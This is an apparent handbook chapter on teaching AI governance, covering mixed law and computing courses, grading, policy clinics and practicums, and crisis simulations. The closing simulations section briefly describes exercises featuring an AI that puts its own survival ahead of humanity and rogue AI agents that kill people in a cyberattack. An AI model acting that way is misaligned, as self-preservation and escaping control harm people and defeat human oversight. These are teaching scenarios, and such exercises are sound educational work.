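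The neglect of other countries is easier to fix, because the diffusion rule affected so many of them. Under the rule, Germany could import chips fairly freely, but Poland, also a NATO and EU member, faced a cap. Students could write a one-page memo, dated February 2025, advising a Polish minister whether to lobby Washington, work through Brussels or wait. The United States abandoned the rule in May, so waiting would have done little harm, but a Polish official planning a data centre that winter could not have known that.

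## Running a joint course for law, policy and computer science students

Joint courses usually rely on mixed teams for students to share knowledge across fields. For example, a policy student drafting an inspection rule for data centres needs to know what inspectors could measure there, and a computing student on the same team may be able to explain. Most students seem to like the courses, but no one appears to have checked whether they learn more than similar students who take law and computing separately.

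### Two choices to make first

*Bridging the Computer Science-Law Divide* sorts joint courses partly by whether all students do the same work or take roles that match their disciplines. Oxford gives everyone the same work. In a course that Georgetown ran with MIT, law students acted as attorneys and MIT students as technical experts. Such roles resemble the jobs many students will do and let them start from what they know. But a law student may finish the course having learned only how to ask an engineer for help.

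The other choice is whether to import one field's methods or integrate the two fields. For example, a law school can import methods from computer science by adding a fairly standard programming class. Importing is easier to get approved, because the approach has already worked in another department, and it lets students go deeper. Integrated courses often have a theme, such as privacy or criminal justice. Integration suits AI governance better, since neither a lawyer nor an engineer can judge alone whether a developer has tested a model well enough to release it.

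A course can combine shared work with separate roles. In Boston University's *Law and Algorithms* (2023), law students lead the legal research and computing students lead the technical research, but everyone has to come to the first team meeting with opinions on the whole assignment. This arrangement is a good default for a new course.

### How six courses organise the work

| Course | Students | Teams | What they produce |
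|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown and MIT | 15 from each school | Two law students and two engineers | A privacy bill |
| Oxford | Equal numbers from law and computer science | Eight students | A product using AI or blockchain |
| Tel Aviv and the Technion | Law students from one, data science and engineering students from the other | Mixed, and fixed for the term | A memo and slides in each class, then an audit of an AI system |
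| Virginia | Law and computing students | Small and mixed | Three short projects, then a longer one |
| Boston University | Law and computing students | Three or four students | Five written projects |
| Stanford | Law students and students from the rest of the university | Up to three students | A policy memo, plus individual work |

Caruso described the Georgetown and MIT course in its fourth year. It began with a one-day boot camp at MIT and continued with weekly classes by video. It ended in Washington, where teams presented their bills to a panel that had included senators and federal trade commissioners. One team compared a federal privacy law with the policies for Amazon and Google home devices, and found that police could learn a lot about a household without a warrant. The design is easy to copy, but 15 students from each school don't divide evenly into pairs, so 14 or 16 would work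 better.

Oxford's groups are twice as large, with eight students each. In *Creating 'bilingual' thinkers*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, Professor Rebecca Williams says that the projects have grown more ambitious each year and that many students understand their own discipline better after seeing it from others' perspectives. Developing a product may give eight people enough to do, but drafting a short bill doesn't. A group of eight also has 28 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, compared with six in a group of four.

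The Israeli course solves the problem of finding time to meet by having teams work together in class. Tel Aviv University and the Technion's *Responsible AI, Law, Ethics & Society* (2026) consists of eight four-hour workshops, and teams submit a half-page memo and a few slides before they leave each one, so they have little chance to split up the work and do it separately at home. Earlier versions also enrolled students from Cornell Tech, and the instructors later planned one with Boston University and Bocconi. A school that can't find a free four-hour block could use Virginia's approach. Students there finish three projects in under four weeks, so a team that works badly together finds out before the final project.

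### Recruiting, calendars and credit

Each school should have its own cap and waiting list, because otherwise the students of whichever school registers first can take all the places. Boston University guarantees each team at least one law student and one computing student. Two from each side is better, because a lone law student can easily end up answering legal questions for three engineers. Policy students can take one of the two law places, as long as each team still has someone who can read a statute.

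Entry requirements should ensure that students know enough about their own field to teach each other, since beginners from different departments would have little to teach. Virginia requires its computing students to have passed a core computing course and to be able to follow a machine learning tutorial on their own, but expects no legal background from them. The equivalent requirement for law and policy students would be a year of law school or a core policy course.

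Differing academic calendars make joint courses harder to schedule. Besides the reading-period clash at Stanford, Virginia's law school had no classes on 5 December 2025, when computing students could still have met. Instructors should list the dates when both schools are in session and schedule the final presentations on those dates. If the schools are far apart, they also have to decide who travels. The University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University (2019) shared the travel by holding Monday classes on one campus and Wednesday classes on the other.

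The same course can be worth different amounts of credit. At Boston University, it carries three credits for law students and four for computing students, who do an extra assignment. The law school expects about 42.5 hours of work per credit:

- 3 credits × 42.5 hours = 127.5 hours
- 13 two-hour classes = 26 hours
- Time left for reading and five projects = about 100 hours

Instructors shouldn't add a full law reading list to a full set of computing assignments. They should also tell law students before enrolment whether the course projects count towards the law school's writing requirement, which they don't at Boston University.

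Instructors need to check access to software before the first class. Boston University's law and computing students couldn't open each other's usual course websites, so the instructors moved everyone to Microsoft Teams. Virginia's computing students need an AI subscription that costs about $20 a month, and a school might prefer to cover that cost.

### Shared words and shared tasks

Computer science students often use the same words as law and policy students to mean different things. To a statistician, a model that "discriminates" well is good at telling cases apart, but to a lawyer the word suggests unlawful discrimination. "Bias" and "privacy" cause similar confusion. Boston University's course spends its first class on what law and algorithms are, and a later one on how each field understands privacy and how privacy differs from secrecy and security.

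Students remember definitions better when they need them for a task. In the Israeli course's class on hiring, data science students proposed measures of fairness such as equal false-positive rates, where the system wrongly flags the same share of each group. Law students asked whether the decision would have been different if the applicant had belonged to another group. The class concluded that no single number measures fairness. Teams could keep a one-page glossary with both meanings of each disputed word, and update it whenever an argument turns out to be about vocabulary.

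The hardest part of designing the course is finding tasks that neither side can do alone. One of the Israeli classes did this well with a case on liability for autonomous vehicles. Students had to examine a model that recognised traffic signs and find out whether its developer had trained it on all kinds of weather, because their argument about who was at fault depended on the answer.

An instructor can test whether a task requires students to work across disciplines by imagining a team with no computing students, and then a team with no law or policy students. If the first team could still write a good answer from the assigned reading, the task is a law assignment. A task that asks a team to "build a chatbot and discuss the legal issues" usually fails the test, because the computing students can build the chatbot on their own while the law students write the discussion without looking at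 it.

### Grading teams and individuals

Team grades reward cooperation, but they can also reward a student who did no work. The Israeli course bases 91% of the grade on team work, so teammates' grades can differ by at most nine points. If a team averages 85% on its shared work, a member who earns no individual marks still gets 77 overall, and one who earns all of them gets 86. The largest possible gap is 25 points at Boston University and 40 for Virginia's computing students. Virginia's weighting is fairer, partly because students write individual reflections on what they learned from each project.

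Stanford largely separates law students from the others. Students outside the law school write a philosophy paper and a group policy memo, which count as much as the technical lab. Law students' grades depend on their research paper. They do the memo only pass or fail, and those who don't take part can't get the top grade.

This arrangement follows each school's rules, but it gives teammates different incentives, because the memo is almost a third of one student's grade while another only has to pass it. The syllabus also doesn't require groups to mix disciplines. If the law school allows it, the instructors should give all teammates the same numerical mark for the memo and count it towards each student's grade.

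Grading curves, which limit how many students can get each grade, create another problem. Suppose a course has 16 law students, two on each of eight teams. If the project decides the whole grade, each pair is tied and the law school has only eight marks to spread over its curve. Grading individual work as well breaks the ties. The instructors can then agree on a mark out of 100 for each student, and each school can convert it to its own grades. Students from different schools might still get different letter grades for the same mark, so the syllabus should explain this.

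### What instructors have found

The instructors of the Israeli course have published its results. They first taught it online in spring 2020, in six four-hour sessions, to about 20 students each from law and data science. Of 44 students, 35 answered the final survey, and 33 of those would recommend the course to a great or very great extent. Even if none of the nine who didn't reply would do so, the share would still be 75%. Students most often said working in mixed teams was the most important component, and their most common suggestion was to make the classes less intense.

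These are good ratings for a course that had to move online at short notice. They don't show that students became better at working with the other profession, because the instructors didn't test that skill before and after the course or compare the students with anyone else. The students may also have been unusually interested in the other field to begin with.

The instructors reported that the opening class was the hardest, because students who had never worked with the other profession immediately had to solve a problem together. During a mock discrimination lawsuit in the second class, a data science student thought about dropping the course because he couldn't argue like the lawyers. In the third class, on credit scoring, one of the top law students said she had never felt so frustrated. The instructors then planned an easier first class, in which students would balance human values against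 technical limits. New joint courses should also start with an easier class of this kind.

The best later evaluation is of a cybersecurity course, not one on AI governance. *Bridging Cybersecurity Practice and Law* (McGuan, Raghavan and colleagues, 2025) studied a joint course that Cleveland State University ran in 2024 and 2025. Students did six hands-on labs, each with legal readings on subjects such as ransomware investigations or data breach laws. In focus groups, computing students called the labs easy and wanted more technical content, while law students struggled and asked for clearer instructions.

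The ratings suggest that it is hard to please both computing and law students. Computing students' average fell from 4.67 out of 5 in 2024 to 4.20 in 2025, and McGuan and colleagues think changes made to help law students may explain the fall. Law students' average was 4.0 both times, below their college's average. The published percentages are consistent with 27 ratings from computing students but as few as four from law students, so small differences are weak evidence.

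The course's grades are even weaker evidence. Law and computing students finished with similar scores, but nearly everyone scored so high that any difference would have been hard to detect. The reported figures are also inconsistent. One passage gives a median final score above 98% in every semester, while another gives medians of about 95% and averages of about 98.5%. The averages and medians may have been swapped. There was no comparison group, so the scores can't show that learning together helped.

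### How joint courses fail

Mixed teams tend to divide projects by discipline, so the law students write and the computing students code. An instructor can often see this in the document's revision history, where each student has edited only one section. Boston University found that teams that divided assignments this way produced weaker work and got lower grades. It also tells students not to make one person the "final editor" of everyone else's work. Halfway through a project, the instructor can check for this division by asking a computing student to explain the legal argument and a law student to explain the test.

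Introductory material for one group bores the other, and attendance may drop in the weeks that cover it. The easiest solution is to separate the groups for two early sessions, so that law and policy students learn the technical basics while computing students learn to read a statute. In the next class, each student teaches one idea to someone from the other group. Separate sessions take more teaching time, but students spend less time on material they already know.

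**A joint course can end when one professor leaves.** *Bridging the Computer Science-Law Divide* found that most joint teaching starts because individual professors want to do it. Work across the two fields earns them minimal credit towards tenure, and one professor called teaching across departments "an administrative nightmare". A course is at risk if only one person at each school has ever taught it, or if no one has written down how it counts towards professors' teaching loads.

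Teaching credit is a budget problem. Boston University's course had four instructors. Giving each of them credit for a full course would mean paying for four courses to offer one, but few people will volunteer for a quarter of a course in credit, because a joint course can take as much work as an ordinary one. A reasonable compromise is to give full credit to one lead instructor from each school and invite others for single classes. The two deans should commit to this in writing for at least three years, and each school should have a second person who has sat in on the course and could take it over.

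A new instructor can build on existing materials. *Teaching Responsible AI Together*, the website of the Israeli course's teaching community, has a sample activity and a form for requesting the rest of the materials. It still lists spring 2023 as the current edition, so some of the cases will need updating. In July 2025, Sarah Scheffler and Gabriel Kaptchuk, one of the Boston University instructors, organised a workshop in Washington for people who teach joint courses. They planned to collect its resources in a community wiki, and they would be good people to ask for advice.

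### A four-person project, from brief to graded bill

Suppose a team of one law student, one policy student and two computing students has six weeks to complete this brief: "AI agents now buy things for consumers. When an agent buys the wrong thing, the consumer often can't find out why. Write a state bill of up to three pages that sets out what records the company must keep, for how long, and who may see them. Test whether the records would settle a dispute."

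In the first week, each student writes half a page on the whole problem, including the parts outside their field. The law student's draft requires companies to "record all actions taken by an AI agent". At the first meeting, it turns out that the law student meant purchases, while the computing students assumed it meant every click, with a screenshot. They work out what each would involve for an invented company with 100,000 customers, whose agents do five tasks a day for each of them and take 40 actions per task:

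- Actions: 100,000 × 5 × 40 = 20 million a day
- Text records at 2 kilobytes each: 40 gigabytes a day
- Screenshots at 500 kilobytes each: 10 terabytes a day

Screenshots would take up 250 times as much space. The law student also objects that they could show a customer's bank balance or medical appointments, and that police or the other side in a lawsuit might ask for them, so the team drops screenshots.

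In the third week, the computing students invent 20 disputes, half caused by the agent's mistake and half by the customer's. The law and policy students then read the records without knowing the answers and decide who was at fault. Suppose they get nine right when the records show only the time, seller, item and price, which is no better than guessing. When the records also show the customer's instruction and any approval, they get 17 right. The team then has evidence about what the bill should require records to include.

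The law student finds that American credit card customers generally have 60 days after a bill arrives to dispute a charge. A purchase may take a month to appear on a bill, so customers could need the record for 90 days. The team adds 30 days for an investigation and rewrites the duty:

"For each purchase an AI agent attempts, the provider shall record the customer's instruction, the item, the seller, the price, the time and any approval the customer gave, and shall keep the record for 120 days."

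In the fifth week, another team looks for loopholes and points out that a company could have the AI model summarise the instruction and save only the summary, which might contain the same misunderstanding that caused the bad purchase. The first team adds "in the customer's own words". Meanwhile, the policy student estimates how many complaints the state attorney general's office could handle, and the team decides that customers should be able to get their records directly from the company.

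In the last week, the team submits the bill and defends it for ten minutes. The instructors ask the computing students to explain who may see the records, and the law and policy students to explain why nine out of 20 was a bad result. One instructor from each side marks the bill separately, and they discuss any part where their marks differ by more than two.

| Part of the bill | Available | Awarded |
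|---|---|---|
| The problem and existing law | 10 | 8 |
| Definitions and duties | 20 | 16 |
| The test and how the team used it | 15 | 13 |
| Access, privacy and enforcement | 15 | 9 |
| Team total | 60 | 46 |

The team lost six marks in the last part because the bill has no penalty for missing records. A company that expected to lose a dispute could delete the record and be better off.

The other 40 marks are individual, with 10 for the first-week answer, 20 for the defence and 10 for a short reflection. The law student gets 32, the policy student 31 and the two computing students 36 and 21, so their totals are 78, 77, 82 and 67. The student with 67 built most of the test but couldn't explain who was allowed to see the records.

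## Running clinics and practicums that produce real policy work

In a clinic or practicum, students write for someone outside the school who needs the work. Students at several American universities have helped write comments on federal AI policy, but cases in which their work clearly changed a rule are much harder to find.

### How a clinic takes on a client

A law clinic works like a small law office inside a law school. When someone asks for help, the supervising lawyer finds out what they want, when they need it and whether students could do the work well. If the clinic takes the case, both sides sign a letter setting out what the clinic will do, who approves the final text and what happens when the term ends.

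Before signing, the lawyer checks for conflicts of interest by comparing the new client with current and past ones. A clinic that advises a state agency on buying AI software usually can't also represent someone suing the agency over that software. The check should cover students too, since one of them may have spent the summer at a law firm working for the other side.

State courts have student practice rules, which let law students do some of a lawyer's work under a licensed lawyer's supervision. The rules usually require the client's consent and that the student has completed a certain amount of study. They matter most for work in court. Students don't need them to comment on a proposed federal rule, because anyone can do that. But students who tell a client what the law requires are giving legal advice, so a lawyer has to check it.

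The duty of confidentiality covers almost everything the clinic learns about a client. Students can't discuss the client's plans with friends at other organisations or paste a draft into a chatbot that the clinic hasn't approved. Policy and computing students on the team need the same instructions, because many have never worked for a client.

Because clinics have a duty to keep their clients' information confidential, much of their work never becomes public. In the BU-MIT clinic, law students at Boston University advise students at both universities whose research or inventions raise legal questions. For example, a student who wants to test a company's AI system for flaws might ask whether the test would break computer crime law. Good advice could make important research possible, but the clinic couldn't publish that advice without the client's permission.

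### Credits

The ABA still requires law students to earn six experiential credits. In May 2025, its accreditation council proposed raising the requirement to 12. ABA Journal's *ABA Legal Ed council holds off on experiential learning recommendations* reports that the proposal drew 343 pages of comments and 52 deans signed a letter asking the council to slow down. The council postponed the start from 2030 to at least 2032, then withdrew the plan that August. Opponents worried about tuition and about part-time students with full-time jobs. Deborah Jones Merritt, a retired law professor who supported the plan, argued that a school requiring fewer than 12 upper-level credits could hardly claim to offer even a minimally adequate professional education.

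The number could change again because the council's review of its standards will include experiential learning, according to ABA Journal's *ABA Legal Ed council will stand up new committee examining accreditation standards*. In November 2026, the council voted to loosen rules on first-year teachers, admissions and in-person credit hours (Hill, 2026, *ABA Legal Ed council votes to loosen faculty, course requirements*).

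The ABA's *Standard 304. Experiential Courses* (2025) requires an experiential course to give students several chances to practise, with feedback, classroom teaching and direct supervision. Clinic work must also involve "advising or representing one or more actual clients", or acting as a neutral third party. A policy paper that students publish in the clinic's own name might therefore not qualify.

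Students may also hope that a long comment will meet their writing requirement. The ABA's 2017–18 rules didn't let a student count one course towards both the writing and experiential requirements, so a school should check the current rule before promising that a course will meet either one.

### How a practicum differs

A practicum partner, such as an agency, a legislator or a non-profit, gets research, a draft or an audit but not a lawyer.

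| | Clinic | Practicum |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aim | The client | The partner and the instructor, by agreement |
| Confidentiality | Lawyers' professional rules | Whatever the agreement and public records law allow |
| Who can do the main work | Mostly law students | Students from any school |
| Publishing results | Only if the client agrees | The agreement can guarantee it |
| Experiential credit | Yes, if it meets the ABA's standard | Depends on the design |

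A practicum suits a policy school better than a clinic because it doesn't need a licensed lawyer and students from any degree program can take the lead. The instructor should warn students that their emails to a public agency may be released to anyone who files a records request.

A law school may be able to classify a practicum as a field placement. This requires a written understanding among the student, the faculty member and someone in authority at the partner organization, as well as supervision by a lawyer or other qualified person. The classification can also vary from term to term. Stanford Law School's *Policy Practicum* lists its AI for Legal Help course as carrying experiential credit in autumn 2024 and winter 2025, but the later listings don't mention experiential credit.

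A programme's name doesn't always show which kind it is. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit, calls its training programmes clinics, but participants mainly study and comment on governments' AI policies and don't represent clients.

### What students have produced

Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic has a longer public record on AI policy than most clinics. In March 2020, two of its students helped researchers comment on a draft White House memo about regulating AI. Cyberlaw Clinic (2020) says one of the students spent several weeks developing the arguments with the researchers who signed the comment. The researchers argued that regulation and innovation can go together, and assessed the memo's use of cost-benefit analysis. The White House issued a final memo that November, but that doesn't show whether the comment affected it.

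In November 2023, the Cyberlaw Clinic and Harvard's Election Law Clinic responded to the Federal Election Commission's questions about AI in campaign advertisements, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Regulatory Comment*. The commission decided in September 2024 not to write a new rule, saying that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied whatever technology a campaign used.

The Cyberlaw Clinic's *Clinic Supports Finale Doshi-Velez, Elena L. Glassman in Submitting AI Comment* (2024) describes a third comment, sent to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The clients, two Harvard computer scientists, asked NIST to support an open platform where marginalised communities could decide how to measure whether language models represent their language and culture well. They also asked NIST to recognise that some checking has to be done when a person uses a model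 for a task. NIST was gathering comments under the Biden executive order that President Trump later revoked.

At UCLA, Tang, Karanicolas and colleagues (2023) responded to a Copyright Office inquiry with *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*. They noted that AI had flourished without legal protection for AI-generated works. In January 2025 the Office concluded that such works didn't need extra protection, but it also had thousands of other comments to draw on. The submission's title page lists six names without roles, so it doesn't show what students contributed.

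New Media Rights, a programme at California Western School of Law, filed a comment arguing that training AI on copyrighted works is fair use. James Thomas, a third-year student, helped research and draft it. In May 2025 the Copyright Office said that some training would be fair use and some would not.

**Stanford.** An earlier policy practicum contributed to *Government by Algorithm*, a 2020 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure. Law and computing students helped research how agencies used AI, and the report concluded that nearly half of the 142 agencies studied had experimented with it. The conference issued a statement on agencies' use of AI that December. Of the four, this practicum has the clearest link between student work and an official document, partly because the conference had asked for the report.

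Someone choosing a clinic should ask for a list of its recent projects, because a clinic known for technology law may not be working on AI in a given year. As an example of the Samuelson Clinic's work in 2023–24, Berkeley Law (2024) cites the clinic's contribution to a guide for nonfiction authors on defamation, privacy and publicity rights.

### Projects that build AI tools

In many courses described as AI clinics or practicums, students build tools for legal services. In AI for Legal Help, Stanford students work with legal aid groups and courts that want to use AI to help people facing eviction, debt collection or domestic violence. They can take it for up to two quarters, at two or three units each, and most sections have 16 places. Teams might produce a prototype, a dataset or a way to score an AI system's answers. At Suffolk, students build tools for courts and legal aid organisations,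 and a newer clinic is designing an AI-enabled process for resolving low-conflict divorces and other family cases online, according to National Law Review's *The Law School Deans Driving AI Innovation in Legal Education* (2026).

This work is useful, but it mostly teaches students to use AI rather than govern it. Stanford's scoring methods come closest to governance, because a court could require a minimum score before buying an AI tool.

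### Five lessons from Georgetown

In *5 lessons for teaching law and technology*, Tashea and Porcaro describe a practicum on criminal justice technology that they taught at Georgetown's law school. One group of three students analysed the work of court-appointed defence lawyers in Harris County for the Texas Criminal Justice Coalition, and another group of three mapped changes to Maryland's justice system for a state office. Students were expected to spend 10 hours a week on the project outside class.

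1. **Teach practical skills.** Students received a list of resources and had to find out for themselves how to do statistics or systems modelling. Tashea and Porcaro later decided that a structured introduction for each project would have been better.
2. **Use class time for projects.** They set aside one class about a month into the term, after students had written a memo defining their project's scope, and another to rehearse the final presentations.
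3. **Respond quickly.** Students checked in with partners often and revised their work in response. The instructors changed assignments during the term in the same way.
4. **Lecture for beginners.** All the students cared about criminal justice, but only one had taken a criminal law course beyond the compulsory first-year one.
5. **Teach by doing.** A 75-minute game about evaluating a prisoner re-entry programme was much more popular than the early lectures.

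These are two instructors' reflections on one small course, and they didn't measure whether the changes helped. The second lesson is still the most useful for AI policy projects, because a team that misunderstands its question in week 2 can waste a month before anyone notices.

### A project on a 14-week calendar

A question is good for a one-term project if it concerns a single rule, the client knows something the government doesn't, and the work can produce a document that is useful even if nobody adopts it. "How should the United States regulate medical AI?" meets none of these criteria.

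Suppose a clinic's client is a non-profit that helps older people appeal when their insurer refuses to pay for care. In Medicare Advantage, the private-plan version of the federal health programme for older Americans, a doctor or other qualified professional must review a refusal based on medical need. The client fears that the government will drop this requirement to make automated decisions easier. The question is whether the government should keep it and, if so, how an insurer could show that the review is genuine.

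This example uses an invented client and a real deadline. EPIC's *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center* records that the White House science office published a request for views on AI and regulatory reform on 26 September 2025. *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Fruits, Sperry and Stout, 2025) is dated 27 October, the last day for responses. The calendar below shows how the work could fit into a term that started on 25 August. The supervisor's hours are estimates.

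| Time | Work | Supervisor hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before term | Intake, conflict check, signed letter | 8 |
| Weeks 1–2 | Training, first client meeting, reading the rule | 5 |
| Weeks 3–4 | Interviews with the client's caseworkers, two-page scope memo | 7 |
| Week 5 | The request appears; team and client narrow the question | 4 |
| Weeks 6–7 | Research and first draft | 9 |
| Week 8 | Comments from the client and supervisor | 6 |
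| Week 9 | Second draft, rehearsal in class, client's approval | 8 |
| Week 10 | Filing on Monday 27 October | 3 |
| Weeks 11–13 | One-page summary for the client, replies to opposing comments | 5 |
| Week 14, after Thanksgiving | Handover memo, closing the file | 3 |
| Total | | 58 |

With the Georgetown workload, the three students' time would be:

- Project work: 3 students × 10 hours × 14 weeks = 420 hours
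- Each student, with a two-hour weekly class: 140 + 28 = 168 hours

That is almost exactly the 170 hours a four-credit course would require at 42.5 hours per credit. A supervisor with four such teams would need 32 hours before the term and about 14 hours a week during it, plus time to teach the class. A fifth team would probably mean less careful editing.

In August, nobody at the clinic would have known the request was coming, so the scope memo should name a second product that doesn't depend on a deadline, such as a petition asking the health agency to strengthen the review requirement. Both would require much the same research.

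The project's scope is likely to grow in week 5, when the team reads the full request and wants to answer all of it. A five-page answer about one rule, using the caseworkers' records, would give officials something they didn't already have. The client may also want to challenge the request itself. EPIC urged the White House to withdraw it, and students should discuss with the client whether to do the same, answer the questions or do both.

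The client needs all of week 8 to review the draft, since a small non-profit may have only one person who can approve it, and that person has other work. In the rehearsal, another team could play an official who wants to remove the rule. If the students can't say how many appeals succeed after a doctor looks at the case again, they still have several days to find out.

The handover memo should list what the team filed, every source, the promises it made to the client and the next likely decision, with names and dates. A new student should be able to read it in an hour and take over.

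### Whom to represent

NYU's Technology Law and Policy Clinic works for non-profits, governments and individuals who can't otherwise afford a lawyer, according to Faculty Advance's *Faculty Spotlight*. Serving such clients is a sensible default for AI policy clinics, because a large developer can pay a law firm to comment on a rule, while a tenants' group whose members lost housing because of a screening algorithm probably can't.

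The best argument for taking companies as clients is that most law graduates will work for private clients, and small startups can also struggle to pay for advice. Business clinics already represent startups. A policy clinic, though, should accept a company only if the company needs help more than the other applicants do. The director should also tell clients if an AI company funds the clinic or its university centre, because they may reasonably wonder who influences the advice.

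Governments are attractive clients because they can act on recommendations. A state agency without technical staff might use students' procurement guidance the next month. But a clinic that advises the agency may later have to turn away people the agency has harmed, so a school with both a clinic and a practicum could send government work to the practicum.

A clinic can easily refuse work for election campaigns, because American universities with charitable tax status can't support a candidate. Requests from advocacy groups are harder to decide, because federal tax law generally doesn't treat a comment on an agency's rule as lobbying but limits how much a university can urge legislators to pass a particular bill. The clinic should ask the university's lawyers before students start calling legislators.

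A clinic that always takes the same side of AI disputes will put off students who disagree with it. It can avoid some of this by choosing clients with different interests over several years and by publishing its criteria for selecting them. It shouldn't take a weak project just to look balanced.

### When students disagree with the client

In a clinic, the client decides what a policy comment argues for, within the law and professional rules. Students should tell the client if an argument is weak or would hurt other people, but they can't soften it without permission or later publish an attack on it that draws on what the client told them. Representing someone doesn't mean endorsing their views, though this is easier to accept in a criminal case than in a policy comment that looks like the student's own opinion.

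The clinic should describe its projects before students enrol and let them rank their choices. A student with a serious objection can then join another team. One with doubts can write a private page on the best case against the client's position, which would also help the client, since opponents are likely to make the same points.

Students in a practicum can have more freedom to publish their work if the instructor negotiates it before the project starts. Suppose a city asks students to audit its benefits software, and they find that it wrongly flags many disabled claimants. The agreement should let the city correct facts and remove personal data, but not block publication of the findings. If the city refuses that clause, the students should know before they start that their audit may never be public.

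### When the calendars don't match

The White House request happened to fit the autumn term. *The Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, is dated 31 July, when most students were away. Harvard's clinic filed a comment for the Center for Democracy and Technology on 12 September 2022, so someone must have started work on it before most students had settled into the term.

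Legislative calendars are also hard to fit into an academic term. The Illinois Senate held hearings on nearly 50 AI bills on 9 and 10 April 2026 (Schweikert, 2026, *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate*). Those hearings fell in week 13 of a term that began on 12 January. In California, a bill on lawyers' use of generative AI passed the Senate on 30 January, but the Assembly had until late August to act (Bhavsar and House, 2026, *AI Legal Watch*). Students who started work on the bill in January would have had to leave before the legislative process ended.

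The supervisor can partly fit the clinic's work to the legislative calendar by having students draft in the autumn, because most state legislatures start work in January. An autumn team would write the bill and an explanation of each section, and a spring team would prepare testimony and amendments. One paid student could cover the summer. The clinic's letter to the client should promise only what the supervisor can finish alone if a student leaves, since the clinic's duties to a client continue after the term ends.

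### Outputs and effects

Clinics can easily count outputs such as filed comments, and annual reports tend to be full of them. Clinics can rarely show that a comment changed a rule, because they would have to show that the rule would have been different without the students' work.

California's rules on automated decisions show the difficulty. In February 2025, Jung objected in *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* that the draft definition covered "virtually all software". After the state privacy agency narrowed the definition, a coalition complained in EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking* that an employer could now escape the rules by deciding for itself that a tool fell outside them. According to *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* (Joglekar, Mushahwar and Wagner, 2025), the agency's board approved the final rules in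 July.

A clinic that had filed a comment like Jung's could truthfully have reported that the agency then narrowed the definition. But others had asked for the same change, including the International Center for Law & Economics, whose *ICLE Scholars Available to Discuss Unintended Privacy Consequences* (2025) still called the final rules too broad. A clinic on the coalition's side could have done equally good work and seen the rule move away from what it asked for. So instructors should not grade students on whether the agency agreed with them.

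Crowded dockets make it even harder to trace a comment's influence. The Copyright Office's AI inquiry drew more than 9,000 comments in two months, according to Chamber of Progress' *AI Copyright Comment Period Closes at USCO* (2023). Commenters have almost no way to know whether they influenced the Office unless it cites their comment or uses its distinctive wording or evidence.

Draft bills are easier to trace. In *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) compared 1,804 American bills on AI and automated decisions with model bills written by outside groups. One model bill, from the Lawyers' Committee, was the basis of the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 and shared substantial language with 11 other bills. A clinic could search bills for its own sentences in the same way. A match suggests that someone copied the text, directly or through another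 bill, but it doesn't show that the bill passed or that its sponsor needed the clinic's help.

Clinics that work on one issue for years can make stronger claims about their influence on policy. Berkeley Law says its Policy Advocacy Clinic, which puts law and public policy students on the same teams, helped nine states repeal fees charged to families with children in the juvenile justice system. "Helped" could mean writing the bill or testifying once, but repeals in nine states would be hard to explain as coincidence. An AI clinic could use the same method by working on one problem, such as automated benefit cuts, in one state after another.

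Before filing a comment, the team should write down the exact change it wants and who else is asking for it. When the final rule appears, a later team can compare it with the requested change, look for the comment in the agency's explanation, and ask an official which submissions were useful. The clinic can then report, for example, that "we and four other groups asked for a 30-day appeal period, and the final rule has one", and say whether the agency cited the clinic's evidence.

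## Running simulations and crisis exercises

A simulation lets students practise handling a national emergency in an afternoon, which they can't do in a clinic. Several organisations have built exercises about advanced AI that an instructor can adapt for a class. Studies from political science courses are mixed on whether simulations improve exam results, so simulations are better for practising decisions than for teaching the law.

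### Exercises already in use

Intelligence Rising is a game in which states and companies race to develop advanced AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Intelligence Rising* describes how the game has changed since 2018. In the first version, players could try anything, and an expert facilitator decided what happened. Later versions set each actor's powers, resources and research options, and added rules for resolving actions and random events. These changes made the game more consistent and let facilitators with less expertise run it.

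The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, built an exercise around it. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertises a session, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, whose scenario opens in January 2028, when a leading American company has an AI system as good at coding as its best engineers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI system in another session. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, he says he rolled dice to determine his character's values and got an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

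RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of "Day After" exercises on advanced AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one that suits a university class well because it takes two hours and players don't have to prepare. Players act as the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out.

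| | Intelligence Rising | AI 2027 exercise | Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | The US, China and AI developers | The US government, an AI company, China, the press and public, and the AI systems | US cabinet-level officials |
| Players | Small teams | About 12 | 10–16 |
| Turns | Two years each in early versions | About 30 minutes each, covering one to three months | Two, set a week apart |
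| What decides outcomes | A facilitator at first, then mostly written rules | A facilitator, with dice for uncertain results | A script written in advance |
| Length | Several hours | 3–4 hours | 2 hours |

The designers mostly report what players did rather than what they learned. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on facilitators' experience of 43 Intelligence Rising games. They describe races that made the world less stable and international agreements that players reached but struggled to keep. The AI Futures Project's *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* says that the project's exercise has had positive reviews and that people have found it useful for working out their own views of how AI will develop, but gives no figures.

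All four groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise argued about who was responsible for the attack. Players thought the United States should prepare to confront China if China was behind it, but would need China's help at once to contain AI agents acting alone. The United States could hardly do both, so players looked for steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

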